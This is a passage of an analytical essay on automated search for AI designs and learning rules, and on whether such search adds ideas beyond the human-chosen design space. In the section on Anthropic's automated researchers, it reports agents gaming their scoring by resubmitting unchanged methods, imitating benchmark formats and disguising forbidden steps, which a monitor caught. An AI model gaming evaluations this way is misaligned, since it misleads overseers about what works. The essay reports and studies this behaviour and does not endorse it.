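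AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar loop to programs in general. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts the search may change, and writes the evaluator. Gemini models then propose edits, and candidates that pass easier tests move on to harder ones. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a faster matrix-multiplication routine that cut Gemini's training time by about 1% without changing what the model learned or how it learned.

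DeepMind has since also used AlphaEvolve to find learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary on the training site DAIR.AI Academy, describes a search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The search produced a variant of regret minimisation, a method in which a player shifts towards actions that would have worked better. The variant adjusts its discounting according to how volatile learning has been. The summary reports that the discovered algorithms outperformed the best existing ones.

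### DiscoRL: a learning rule

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a strong candidate for the kind of search result that Byrnes had not seen. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it as a reinforcement-learning rule that a machine discovered from the experience of many agents.

People normally write the loss function that tells a reinforcement-learning agent how to change. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network defines it. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets towards which the agent should move. The agent also makes extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and the meta-network determines what they come to predict. The design space is therefore the set of all possible weights for the meta-network, written $\eta$. In simplified form, an agent with weights $\theta$ learns by

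$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step and $L_\eta$ is the loss that the meta-network defines. After $K$ such updates, the search measures the agent's performance $J(\theta_K)$ and works backwards through the updates to find how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered it:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_K}\,\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}$$

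The method averages this meta-gradient over a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusts $\eta$ accordingly. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is useless. The method is still black-box search, even though it uses gradients.

The search refines a single rule in small steps, so counting candidates is not meaningful, and computation is a better measure of the search's size. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that the search for the final rule, Disco103, used 2,048 of Google's TPU chip cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. An earlier rule, Disco57, reached its best form after roughly 34 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games.

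Oh and colleagues compared DiscoRL with the best human-designed rules, and report that it outperformed them or was competitive on several benchmarks. Disco57 came from a search on Atari games, so its result on those games is weak evidence of generality, even though the agents in the test were new. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that the search hadn't used. The team then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those in the search. Adding more environments, and more varied ones, to the search produced better rules.

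After the search, the team examined what the unlabelled predictions meant. Some were predictions of large rewards, and others of how random the agent's future choices would be. Researchers could now form a hypothesis about such predictions, although the search had not needed one.

Oh and colleagues released the code and Disco103's weights, and outsiders have tested the rule. Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared it with DQN, a well-known human-designed rule from the previous decade, using small networks and only 4 million training steps. The Atari agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over five agents. Higher scores are better.

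| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN won four of the six. This suggests that someone with a small network and a small budget shouldn't assume the discovered rule is the better choice. It doesn't contradict the *Nature* result, which came from large image-reading networks and 200 million steps on Atari.

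*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also found that the ranking depended on the task. In a continuing version of Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to meet a ball, Disco103 scored 0.939 and DQN 0.769. On a tracking task, DQN led 0.964 to 0.731. When Luo reversed the agent's controls partway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. Its lead disappeared once both methods could store the same amount of past experience, so the difference came largely from storage rather than the learning rule.

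Disco103 has done better in some tests with several agents, although the search that found it used only single-agent games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO, a human-designed method for teams, scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with but 2.99 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, partly because its agents blocked or collided with them less often.

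None of these three projects repeated the original comparison at full scale. Gaspard did repeat the search on a smaller scale, starting from random weights and using sixteen artificial games whose rules came from random neural networks. After 616 GPU-hours, the new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 evaluation games, including six designed by humans, but DQN still did better on most of them. So the search procedure works outside DeepMind, though it is unclear how much computation it takes to find a competitive rule.

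DeepMind's researchers chose the environments, the form of the meta-network, its inputs and outputs, and reward as the objective in advance. In a commentary for *Nature*, Lehman (2025) identifies the design space as the main conceptual advance. It was broad enough to contain new rules but smooth enough for the search to make progress in small steps. He argues that radically different kinds of reinforcement learning lay outside it, and that reaching them would take new human insight. He also doubts that a long sequence of small improvements will lead to unlimited innovation.

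### ASI-ARCH: layers for language models

ASI-ARCH, a system from the Generative AI Research Lab in Shanghai, rewrites code, whereas DiscoRL's search could only adjust numbers within a fixed network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ASI-ARCH to look for better forms of linear attention, which processes long texts with less computation than full attention. Their paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, was previously titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

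The search starts from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention model. Its layers keep a fixed-size memory and, before storing a new value under a key, subtract the value already stored there. Language models rewrite the layer's code. Each proposal builds on one of the ten best designs so far and draws on four others from the top fifty, along with advice people extracted from about 100 research papers. Automatic checks reject near-duplicates and code that lets a model see later tokens. Another model analyses each result and records what seems to have helped.

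Candidates first train at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. Their score is

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over the baseline in training loss and in benchmark accuracy. The function $\sigma$ flattens large values so that neither term dominates. $J$ is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of the design's elegance, efficiency and novelty, so a third of the score comes from judging the code rather than measuring how the network behaves.

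The system ran 1,773 experiments at this scale, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, based on a narrow comparison. On a seven-test average, DeltaNet scored 41.16 and its successor Gated DeltaNet 42.10, while the 105 scored between 42.37 and 44.58. All of them were trained on a billion tokens, about three per parameter. A common rule of thumb is around twenty, so the ranking might change with more training.

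The small tests were useful for screening but poor at ranking. HyenaMAFR scored highest of the 105 designs at 20 million parameters but ranked about two-thirds of the way down at 340 million. The top design at 340 million had scored 37.03 in the small test, compared with HyenaMAFR's 40.69. Some of this change in ranking could be noise, since the small test used only 500 questions per benchmark.

The team then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01 on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed model in the comparison, and 51.04 for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues correctly describe FusionGatedFIRNet's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's (0.97 points against 0.34), but both gains are small, and the ratio sounds more impressive than the 0.63-point lead over Mamba2. One of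 the other finalists scored below Mamba2.

The gain also shrank on tests that the search had not used. FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests used in the search and by 0.25 on six new ones. Across all five finalists, the average gains were 0.77 and 0.29. Some improvement therefore extends beyond the original tests, but much of the headline figure comes from the benchmarks that guided the search. A single test can also move these averages a lot. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below the older DeltaNet, and most of that gap came from one reading test.

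The finalists among the discovered designs were also 18 to 32% slower to train than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. The comparison gave every model the same number of tokens, so it doesn't show how DeltaNet would do if it trained for as long as the finalists did.

Applying the results to other models gives better evidence that the search found something general. Most of the strongest designs send information along several parallel paths and learn how much to use each one. ASI-ARCH turned such patterns into design rules and applied them to other models with 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA, the only model with a large gain, resembles DeltaNet and started with the lowest score.

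Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program search, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%, and ASI-ARCH's best designs scored higher. Its advantage came from what the team had built around the language model. Two short reruns of ASI-ARCH with a newer model progressed similarly, though the team ran these too. The code and the 105 architectures are public, so anyone with enough computing power could test the finalists for longer or on other data.

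ASI-ARCH was free to redesign one kind of layer within a model that people had otherwise specified. This is less confined than a choice among four layer types, and the paper presents the system as free from the human-defined design spaces of earlier searches. But people still chose the baseline, the training data, the benchmarks and the papers. They also required that each layer keep the same inputs and outputs, and that its computation grow more slowly than the square of the text's length.

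### Anthropic's automated researchers: training methods

A search can also look for ways to change how an existing model behaves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used language-model agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The project came from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme. The agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods that reduce one failure without making the model less capable.

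A candidate is a complete program that trains a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Five agents work in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey, a leaderboard and a forum for findings. Before a run, an agent must write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor compares the paper with the code. The scores still decide which candidate wins. The project produced 1,601 methods.

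The evaluator uses three to five safety benchmarks for each failure. On benchmark $b$, it measures how much of the distance between the untrained model's score $s_b^0$ and a perfect score of 1 the method has closed, and then takes the geometric mean over $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}, \qquad G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but $G$ is zero. A method has to improve the score on every benchmark to get a $G$ above zero. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly lowers the model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

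For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is an easy baseline to beat, since that model has had no special training against the failure. The selected methods also kept their gains when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure and conversation length, they did well in Petri, a tool in which a language model acts out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because a search that used only one found methods that didn't generalise.

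The team also recruited 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours each devising methods and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the search took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and could learn from each result, whereas the people had about four ideas per failure and never saw a score. Because the score is a geometric mean, missing one benchmark reduces a good idea's score to zero, and people who couldn't see this couldn't fix it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

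Thirty further runs that started from the human ideas did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents mostly relied on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods extended a published approach by retraining the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. The team excluded all 39, only one of which had ranked in the top three among attempts on the same failure.

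People chose the failures, benchmarks, target models and time limit in advance, and banned the agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of stronger models. The code and benchmarks are public, but the team ran the held-out tests, the audits and the human comparison itself.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose problems that existing benchmarks can score, so their results don't resolve a concern about research tasks that have no clear test of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers could produce convincing work on such tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and that developers could become falsely confident that a model is safe.

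Claude Sonnet 5 also used the method to search for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the small ones and slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 itself. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early version's Petri score to 65% using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is striking for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the search was optimising the Petri score directly, which it had not done for the small models.

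## The objection that search only moves the work of finding ideas

A search can return only designs that its design space can express, and it is likely to return only those its proposal generator tends to produce. People set up the design space and the proposal generator in every search described so far, including ASI-ARCH and DiscoRL. So one can object that people had finished the creative work before either search began.

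Suppose a search draws its candidates independently, and let $q(a)$ be the probability that the proposal generator produces design $a$ on a single draw. After $n$ draws, the probability that the search returns $a$ is at most $n\,q(a)$, because it can't return a design it never drew. If $a$ lies outside the design space, $q(a)$ is zero and more computing power doesn't help. If $q(a)$ is one in a billion, a thousand draws give at most a one-in-a-million chance of returning $a$. A search that builds on earlier results changes $q$ as it goes, but it still can't reach a design that no sequence of its edits would produce.

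The strong version of the objection is that search adds nothing, because whoever built the search space and the proposal generator already had all the ideas. The weak version is that search adds less than it seems to.

The strong version of the objection confuses listing a good design with identifying it. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who knows that the PIN is one of 10,000 four-digit numbers. The thief has the complete list but still can't withdraw any money. Similarly, someone who writes down four layer types and five slots has specified 1,024 designs without learning which is best.

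A defender of the strong version could answer that picking from a list isn't creative. Cziko distinguishes choosing among fixed options, as when someone tries ten keys in a lock, from recombining parts into things with new properties. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a deadly gas, but together they form table salt. Cziko thinks nobody can initially predict such properties in detail from the parts, so somebody has to try the combinations. This claim is too broad for neural networks, since the *Olmo Hybrid* theorem predicts what a recurrence and an attention layer can do together. But when nobody has predicted what a combination will do, the person who listed its parts hasn't yet had the idea.

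The weak version is true to a degree that can differ from one search to the next, and random sampling can test this. Suppose the best design a search finds scores 72. If random designs from the same space score 70 on average, the space accounts for most of the performance. If they score 40 on average, the search has added a lot.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search procedures perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, which seems to support the objection.

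Let $X$ be a finite set of designs and $Y$ a finite set of scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives each design a score, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ problems. A procedure chooses each new design on the basis of the designs and scores it has seen, and never tries the same design twice. Write $d_m$ for the list of its first $m$ scores, in order. Then for any two procedures $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

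Any measure of success that depends only on these scores, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both. Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring design, does no better on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst, even when the aim is to find a maximum. Neither beats random search on average. A procedure that beats random search on some problems must do worse on average across the others.

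The proof works by counting the problems that produce each list of scores. If three designs, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. One procedure tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. The second procedure gets the scores 1, 1 when A and B both score 1, whatever C scores, so this happens in two of the eight problems. Each of the other three possible pairs of scores also occurs in two problems, and the same is true for the first procedure. In general, a fixed procedure and a list of $m$ scores determine which $m$ designs the procedure tried. The list gives the value of $f$ for those designs, and $f$ can take any value for the rest, so $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ problems produce that list, whatever the procedure. A procedure that makes random choices is a mixture of fixed ones, so the result applies to it too.

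Averaging over all problems is like rolling a separate die for each design's score. Knowing that CRWAR scores well then doesn't help predict the score of ARWAR, although the two differ in only one layer. Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces problems like this. But they also show that search procedures perform equally well when averaged over all kinds of structure, so a search beats random search only if it matches the particular structure of the problems it is used on. Their example is the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), for which years of research have produced algorithms that suit the cases researchers care about.

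So a search needs an assumption about its problems, but the theorem doesn't require that assumption to be about mechanism. The assumption that designs differing in one layer usually have similar scores can be enough to make hill climbing worthwhile, and it involves no claim about what any layer does. A program, rather than a person, could supply the assumption by estimating from earlier runs how similar the scores of neighbouring designs are. A procedure could also suit a problem by luck. Wolpert and Macready later wrote in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that the theorem highlights the need to exploit knowledge of the specific problem. That is good advice for someone choosing a procedure, because a lucky match still succeeds but gives no reason to expect success beforehand.

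The theorem also applies to designers who use a mechanism hypothesis to decide which designs to test. Averaged over all problems, their procedure does no better than random search, but the hypothesis helps when it is true of the problem they are working on.

The theorem doesn't support the strong version of the objection, because selecting by score helps even when the scores are random. If each design independently has an even chance of scoring 1, a single random design succeeds half the time, while ten trials in any order include at least one success with probability 1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 99.9%. The theorem makes all ways of choosing the next candidate equal, but trying several candidates and keeping the best is still better than trying one.

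### Counting in bits

One could try to make the weak version precise by measuring how far each stage narrows the possibilities. Narrowing $N$ equally likely candidates to $M$ supplies $\log_2(N/M)$ bits of selection, so each bit halves the number of candidates. For example, if somebody narrows 2<sup>100</sup> possible programs to the 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) designs of the small sequence model, this supplies 90 bits.

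A search then draws 100 designs at random and keeps the best. It is at most 100 times as likely as a single draw to return any particular design, so it adds at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and about 5.2 bits on average. Even at the maximum, the people who wrote the design space supplied 90 of the 96.6 bits, or 93%.

The search's 7% share depends on the starting point, which is chosen outside the search, so it isn't a fact about the search itself and supports the objection less than it seems to. Nobody who wants a sequence model begins by considering 2<sup>100</sup> programs, nearly all of which are useless. Suppose we start instead from the programs a language model writes when asked for a small sequence model, and that one in eight of these is among the 1,024 designs, spread evenly over them. Specifying the space then supplies only 3 bits, and the search's share rises from 7% to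 69%, although the search is exactly the same. If we started from 2<sup>1000</sup> programs, specifying the space would supply 990 bits and the search's share would be below 1%.

Bits also don't measure the value of an idea. Shuffling a pack of cards picks one order out of 52!, which is about 226 bits, but nobody learns anything useful from it. A rule that kept the 1,024 worst programs would supply the same 90 bits as one that kept 1,024 good ones. Learning which of two bottles contains poison can save a life, yet it supplies only one bit.

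The figure of 6.6 bits also applies to a weak kind of search, one that draws designs independently at random. Each further bit doubles the number of trials such a search needs, so supplying 90 bits would take at least 2<sup>90</sup> trials, or about 10<sup>27</sup>. A search that uses earlier scores to choose later trials can do far better. If each slot contributes separately to the score, it can find the best of the 1,024 designs in 16 runs, which supplies 10 bits, while the best of 16 random draws supplies at most 4. With fifty such slots there would be 4<sup>50</sup> designs, or 2<sup>100</sup>, and it could find the best in 151 runs.

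Cziko's examples show when one trial can guide the next. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertiliser learns from each trial whether to use more or less, while a thief who enters a wrong PIN rules out only that number. Whether a search over designs is more like the farmer's or the thief's depends on the problem, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no search procedure does well on every problem.

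### Listing parts and knowing what they do

One reply to the objection is that listing possible parts takes less insight than knowing why they work. White and colleagues give an example from architecture search. Researchers noticed that the best human-made image networks repeat the same pattern of layers, so they had the search design one or two small patterns, called cells, and stacked copies of them in a fixed arrangement. One such search space, NASNet, still contains 10<sup>35</sup> architectures.

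Suppose a cell can take a billion forms and a network stacks eight of them. Requiring all eight cells to be identical cuts the number of possible networks from 10<sup>72</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>, which amounts to about 209 bits of information. Yet anyone who looks at a few diagrams of successful networks could think of this requirement without knowing why repetition helps. The reply is therefore right about the people who write the list, but it is less convincing about the people who invented the parts and the successful networks, who may have needed a great deal of insight.

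A list of possible designs leaves out what each layer does. Suppose two teams receive the code for the same four layer types, the same evaluator and the shell-game task, but only one team learns what the layers do. Both can build all 1,024 designs. The informed team reasons its way to the five designs with one full-attention layer and four recurrences. If the best design is one of these, the informed team needs five training runs to find it, and the other team needs 1,024. Knowing what the layers do therefore provides $\log_2(1024/5)$, or about 7.7 bits, which is more than the best of 100 random draws can provide.

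Once the uninformed team has finished its runs, it has the same design as the informed team but no basis for predicting how the design will behave in untested cases. The informed team can predict, without testing, that the model will fail once there are too many cups for the recurrence's fixed-size summary.

The uninformed team would also struggle to notice that its list was incomplete. If somebody had left the recurrence off, every design would score badly, and the team couldn't tell whether the task was too hard or a part was missing. The informed team would know what kind of part to look for. This supports the weak version of the objection, because knowing what parts do helps people build the next design space as well as search the current one.

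But search can provide evidence for a hypothesis about mechanism, if somebody looks for one. The uninformed team could notice from all 1,024 scores that designs do well only when they contain both a recurrence and full attention, and then ask what each contributes.

### Using one design space many times

A design space can also be used for many searches, so the insight that went into it is needed only once. In the count that starts from 2<sup>100</sup> programs, the space supplies 90 bits once. If a team uses it for a series of unrelated tasks, each with a different best design, every search can add as many as 6.6 bits. After fourteen tasks, the searches could together have supplied more bits than the space did.

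This is a fair answer to the objection that search only moves the work, since automation is often meant to move work to where people do it only once. But it doesn't favour search over hypotheses, because people can reuse hypotheses too. Reuse also has limits. White and colleagues note that most popular design spaces are specific to a task. And if a space lacks a useful part, every search that uses it will miss the designs that need that part.

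### Spaces and proposals that programs generate

People don't have to write the design space in detail. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations, and a language model that writes code isn't confined to a short list of layers. The objector will still ask where the operations or the language model came from. If another search produced them, that search also had a design space and a proposal generator, and the objector can ask where those came from.

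In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) discuss the same regress in human thought. They defend the view that knowledge grows through blind trials and the selection of those that succeed. An obvious difficulty is that scientists don't guess blindly. Stein and Lipton observe that an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about asteroids rather than an unrelated subject. They answer that heuristics guide these guesses and that the heuristics came from earlier trials. A heuristic here is a rule that restricts which ideas a person considers. Other heuristics may have guided the earlier trials, but the chain ends with either an inborn heuristic or a blind guess that happened to work.

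They compare this to the evolution of wings. Half a wing may have helped an animal trap insects even though it was no use for flying, so selection could preserve it until it became useful for something else. Likewise, a heuristic can survive because it solved one problem, and later guide guesses about another.

The regress in AI design can end in the same ways, so it needn't be infinite or end with a person's insight. With current language models, however, it soon leads back to people, because the models learned what plausible code looks like largely from code and papers that people wrote. In AutoML-Zero, by contrast, people chose the operations and the tasks, but random edits produced the programs.

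The no-free-lunch theorem concerns what would justify choosing a search procedure in advance, so it does not require that the chain of causes end in somebody's knowledge. The chain can end instead in a guess that nobody had any reason to trust and that survived because it worked.

Stein and Lipton also reject an easy way to end the regress, which is to say that even inborn heuristics come from blind trials because biological evolution produced the brain. They argue that this would make their theory trivial, since a creature born with every belief it would ever have would then count as learning by trial and error.

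The objection to search can become trivial in the same way. People built the computers and wrote the programming languages, so every result depends on some human idea. If any such idea is enough to deny a search credit, the objection applies equally to AutoML-Zero and to a program that compares five finished networks. To distinguish them, the objector has to say which ideas count. It would be reasonable to count only people's ideas about the task or about designs for it.

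### Trial and error in the theorist's head

The objection assumes that the people who build design spaces find ideas by a different kind of process from search. The psychologist Donald Campbell denied this in a 1960 paper on creative thought. He held that trying things without knowing whether they will work and keeping those that do, which he called blind variation and selective retention, is "fundamental to all inductive achievements". A thinker makes many of these trials mentally. Campbell argued that a real gain in knowledge has to go beyond what anyone can foresee, because a person who could foresee the answer would already have it.

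How much this establishes depends on what "blind" means. Simonton (2022), long the theory's most prominent defender in psychology, concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never defined the word precisely. He also admits that he was wrong to treat blind variations as random, which Campbell had not required them to be. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new word didn't catch on.

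Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of "blind" variation. Variation is random if every variant is equally likely. It is undirected if a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of appearing, which is what biologists mean when they call mutation blind. It is unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether the variant will succeed. Kronfeldner accepts that hypotheses are unjustified but denies that they are undirected, because people working on a problem are more likely to think of ideas that would solve it.

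Kronfeldner also rejects Stein and Lipton's comparison with wings. A half-wing limits what can evolve next, but it doesn't make useful mutations more likely to occur. Scientists use what they know both to form hypotheses and to judge them, so the standards an idea must meet already influence which ideas they produce. She concludes that Campbell's claim is false if "blind" means undirected, and true but nearly empty if it means that people can be wrong.

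Her criticism is persuasive as an objection to a theory of creativity, but the modest claim is still useful in the dispute about search. If theorists' ideas can fail, then theory also depends partly on testing, and nobody can credit a successful theory entirely to the insight behind it. Direction isn't unique to people either. A language model that reads earlier scores before proposing an agent program is more likely to produce something useful than random editing is.

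Simonton tries to settle the matter with a definition. Let $p$ be the initial probability that a person comes up with an idea, $u$ its usefulness, and $v$ how far the person already knew that it would be useful, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea's creativity is

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

The formula gives a creativity of about 0.41 for an unlikely and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch ($p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$, $v = 0.5$). If a sound theory had raised $v$ to 0.9, creativity would fall to about 0.08. By this measure, the better people understand in advance why a design will work, the less creative it is. Simonton says that his version of Campbell's theory follows directly from this definition, which is a good reason not to treat the definition as evidence for the theory. Someone who thinks that deriving a design from a correct theory is highly creative will reject the formula.

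Gabora (2013) raises a different difficulty. Each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria for judging the next, so she argues that one can't treat them as rival candidates from a single generation. Most design searches keep the same evaluator throughout, but a theorist whose design fails may decide that the test measured the wrong thing and change what she is looking for.

Even if Campbell was right about where ideas come from, a theorist can test them differently. She might think of a hundred designs in an afternoon and reject ninety-five because their layers couldn't store what the task requires. This is trial and error, but she uses a hypothesis about the mechanism to reject designs, without any training runs. The two approaches can therefore produce candidates in similar ways but choose among them on different grounds.

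Campbell's account raises a serious problem for the strong version of the objection. Whoever first combined a recurrence and attention in one model used parts that others had invented. If a search adds nothing by combining existing parts, then people who combine them add nothing either, and very few theorists would deserve credit for their designs.

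## Evidence on where the ideas in a search come from

Researchers can partly test how much a search adds to the ideas people put into it. They keep the design space and the training recipe (how long and with what settings each candidate trains) fixed, replace the search procedure with a much simpler one, and measure how much of the gain remains.

Suppose the best earlier design scores $B$. Random designs from the space, under the search's own training recipe, score $R$ on average. The best of $n$ such designs scores $M_n$ on average, where $n$ is as many as the search's budget would pay for, and the search itself returns a design that scores $S$. The gain then has three parts:

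$$S - B = (R - B) + (M_n - R) + (S - M_n)$$

If $B = 60$, $R = 70$, $M_n = 71.5$ and $S = 72$, the space and the recipe account for 10 of the 12 points gained. Keeping the best of many designs adds 1.5, and the procedure's choices of what to try next add 0.5.

The strong version of the objection is that search adds nothing, which implies that $S$ is no higher than $R$. The weak version is that search adds less than it seems to, which requires only that $R - B$ make up much of the gain. If random search does as well as an elaborate procedure, $S - M_n$ is about zero, but $M_n$ may still be far above $R$. Testing the strong version therefore requires a comparison with random sampling.

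### Architecture search in 2019

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) made the comparison with random search. One task was to find a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a recurrent network, for predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier node or from the cell's input and applies one of four operations, which gives 8! × 4<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. The random search trained each candidate for one pass through the data, kept the top quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to a limit of 300 passes.

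In two GPU-days, random search tried more than 300 cells and reached a perplexity of 56.4 on a text task. (Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) ENAS, then a leading search method, had a published perplexity of 56.3, but its cell reached only 58.6 when other researchers retrained it. DARTS, a method that follows gradients, did better than both, at 55.7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS had 2.89%.

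Earlier papers had made random search look much weaker by giving it hardly any tries. On the text task, the ENAS paper tested one random cell and the DARTS paper eight. When Li and Talwalkar reran a variant of their own method with new random seeds, its result changed from 55.5 to 56.5, a larger difference than DARTS's remaining lead of 0.7. Their results support the weak version, because the elaborate parts of these procedures contributed little, but not the strong version, because random search still had to pick one cell from hundreds.

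Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS EVALUATION IS FRUSTRATINGLY HARD*, compared search methods with random sampling, which is the harder test for a search to pass. They paired each of eight search methods with each of five image datasets. For each pairing, they used the same recipe to train eight random designs from the method's own space and eight designs the method had found, then compared the average accuracies. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the searched designs did worse than the random ones. The largest gain was 2.87%, and only PDARTS was ahead on all five datasets.

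The training recipe mattered more than the search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, first with a plain recipe and then with one that added longer training, wider layers and several ways of altering the images. The second recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the largest gain any search made over random designs on that dataset was 0.69. Layer width is arguably part of the design, but people chose to change it, so the gain didn't come from a search.

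They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst 96.18% and the best 97.56%. A search that always found the best of the 214 would have beaten the average by only about half a point, and retraining a design with a new random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. This comes close to what the strong version predicts, but only for this space. When the team replaced the available operations with deliberately clumsy ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The team attributes most of the accuracy to the hand-designed arrangement that all the designs share. The experts who built the space had made bad designs hard to find, so a search could improve little on a random choice.

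### Spaces where random search fails

AutoML-Zero builds learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and nearly every random program in its search space is useless. A single random draw scores about as badly as guessing, so almost all of the final program's ability can be credited to the search. Real and colleagues found that evolution beat random search in this space, and by a wider margin on harder tasks. White and colleagues similarly report in their survey that random search does well in spaces that experts have filled with good designs but badly in large, varied ones.

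When good designs are very rare, random draws will almost certainly miss them, so a search has to learn from its failures or start near a good design. The 2019 results therefore show that researchers were testing procedures for choosing the next candidate in spaces where those procedures could hardly matter, not that the procedures are useless.

### Random draws from a language model

When a language model writes the candidates, even a random sample contains a great deal of human knowledge. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much an evolutionary loop adds to such samples. Their main experiment was on mathematics rather than AI designs, but the loop works the same way.

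They took nine problems that DeepMind had given to AlphaEvolve. In one, a program has to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The team spent 20 dollars per problem on each of three methods, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve from Sakana AI, where Risi works. The second was random search, which sends the model the same request again and again and keeps the best program. The third method asks the model for 20 programs, then shows it three of those that ran, chosen at random and not by score, and asks for 20 more. It starts afresh after ten rounds.

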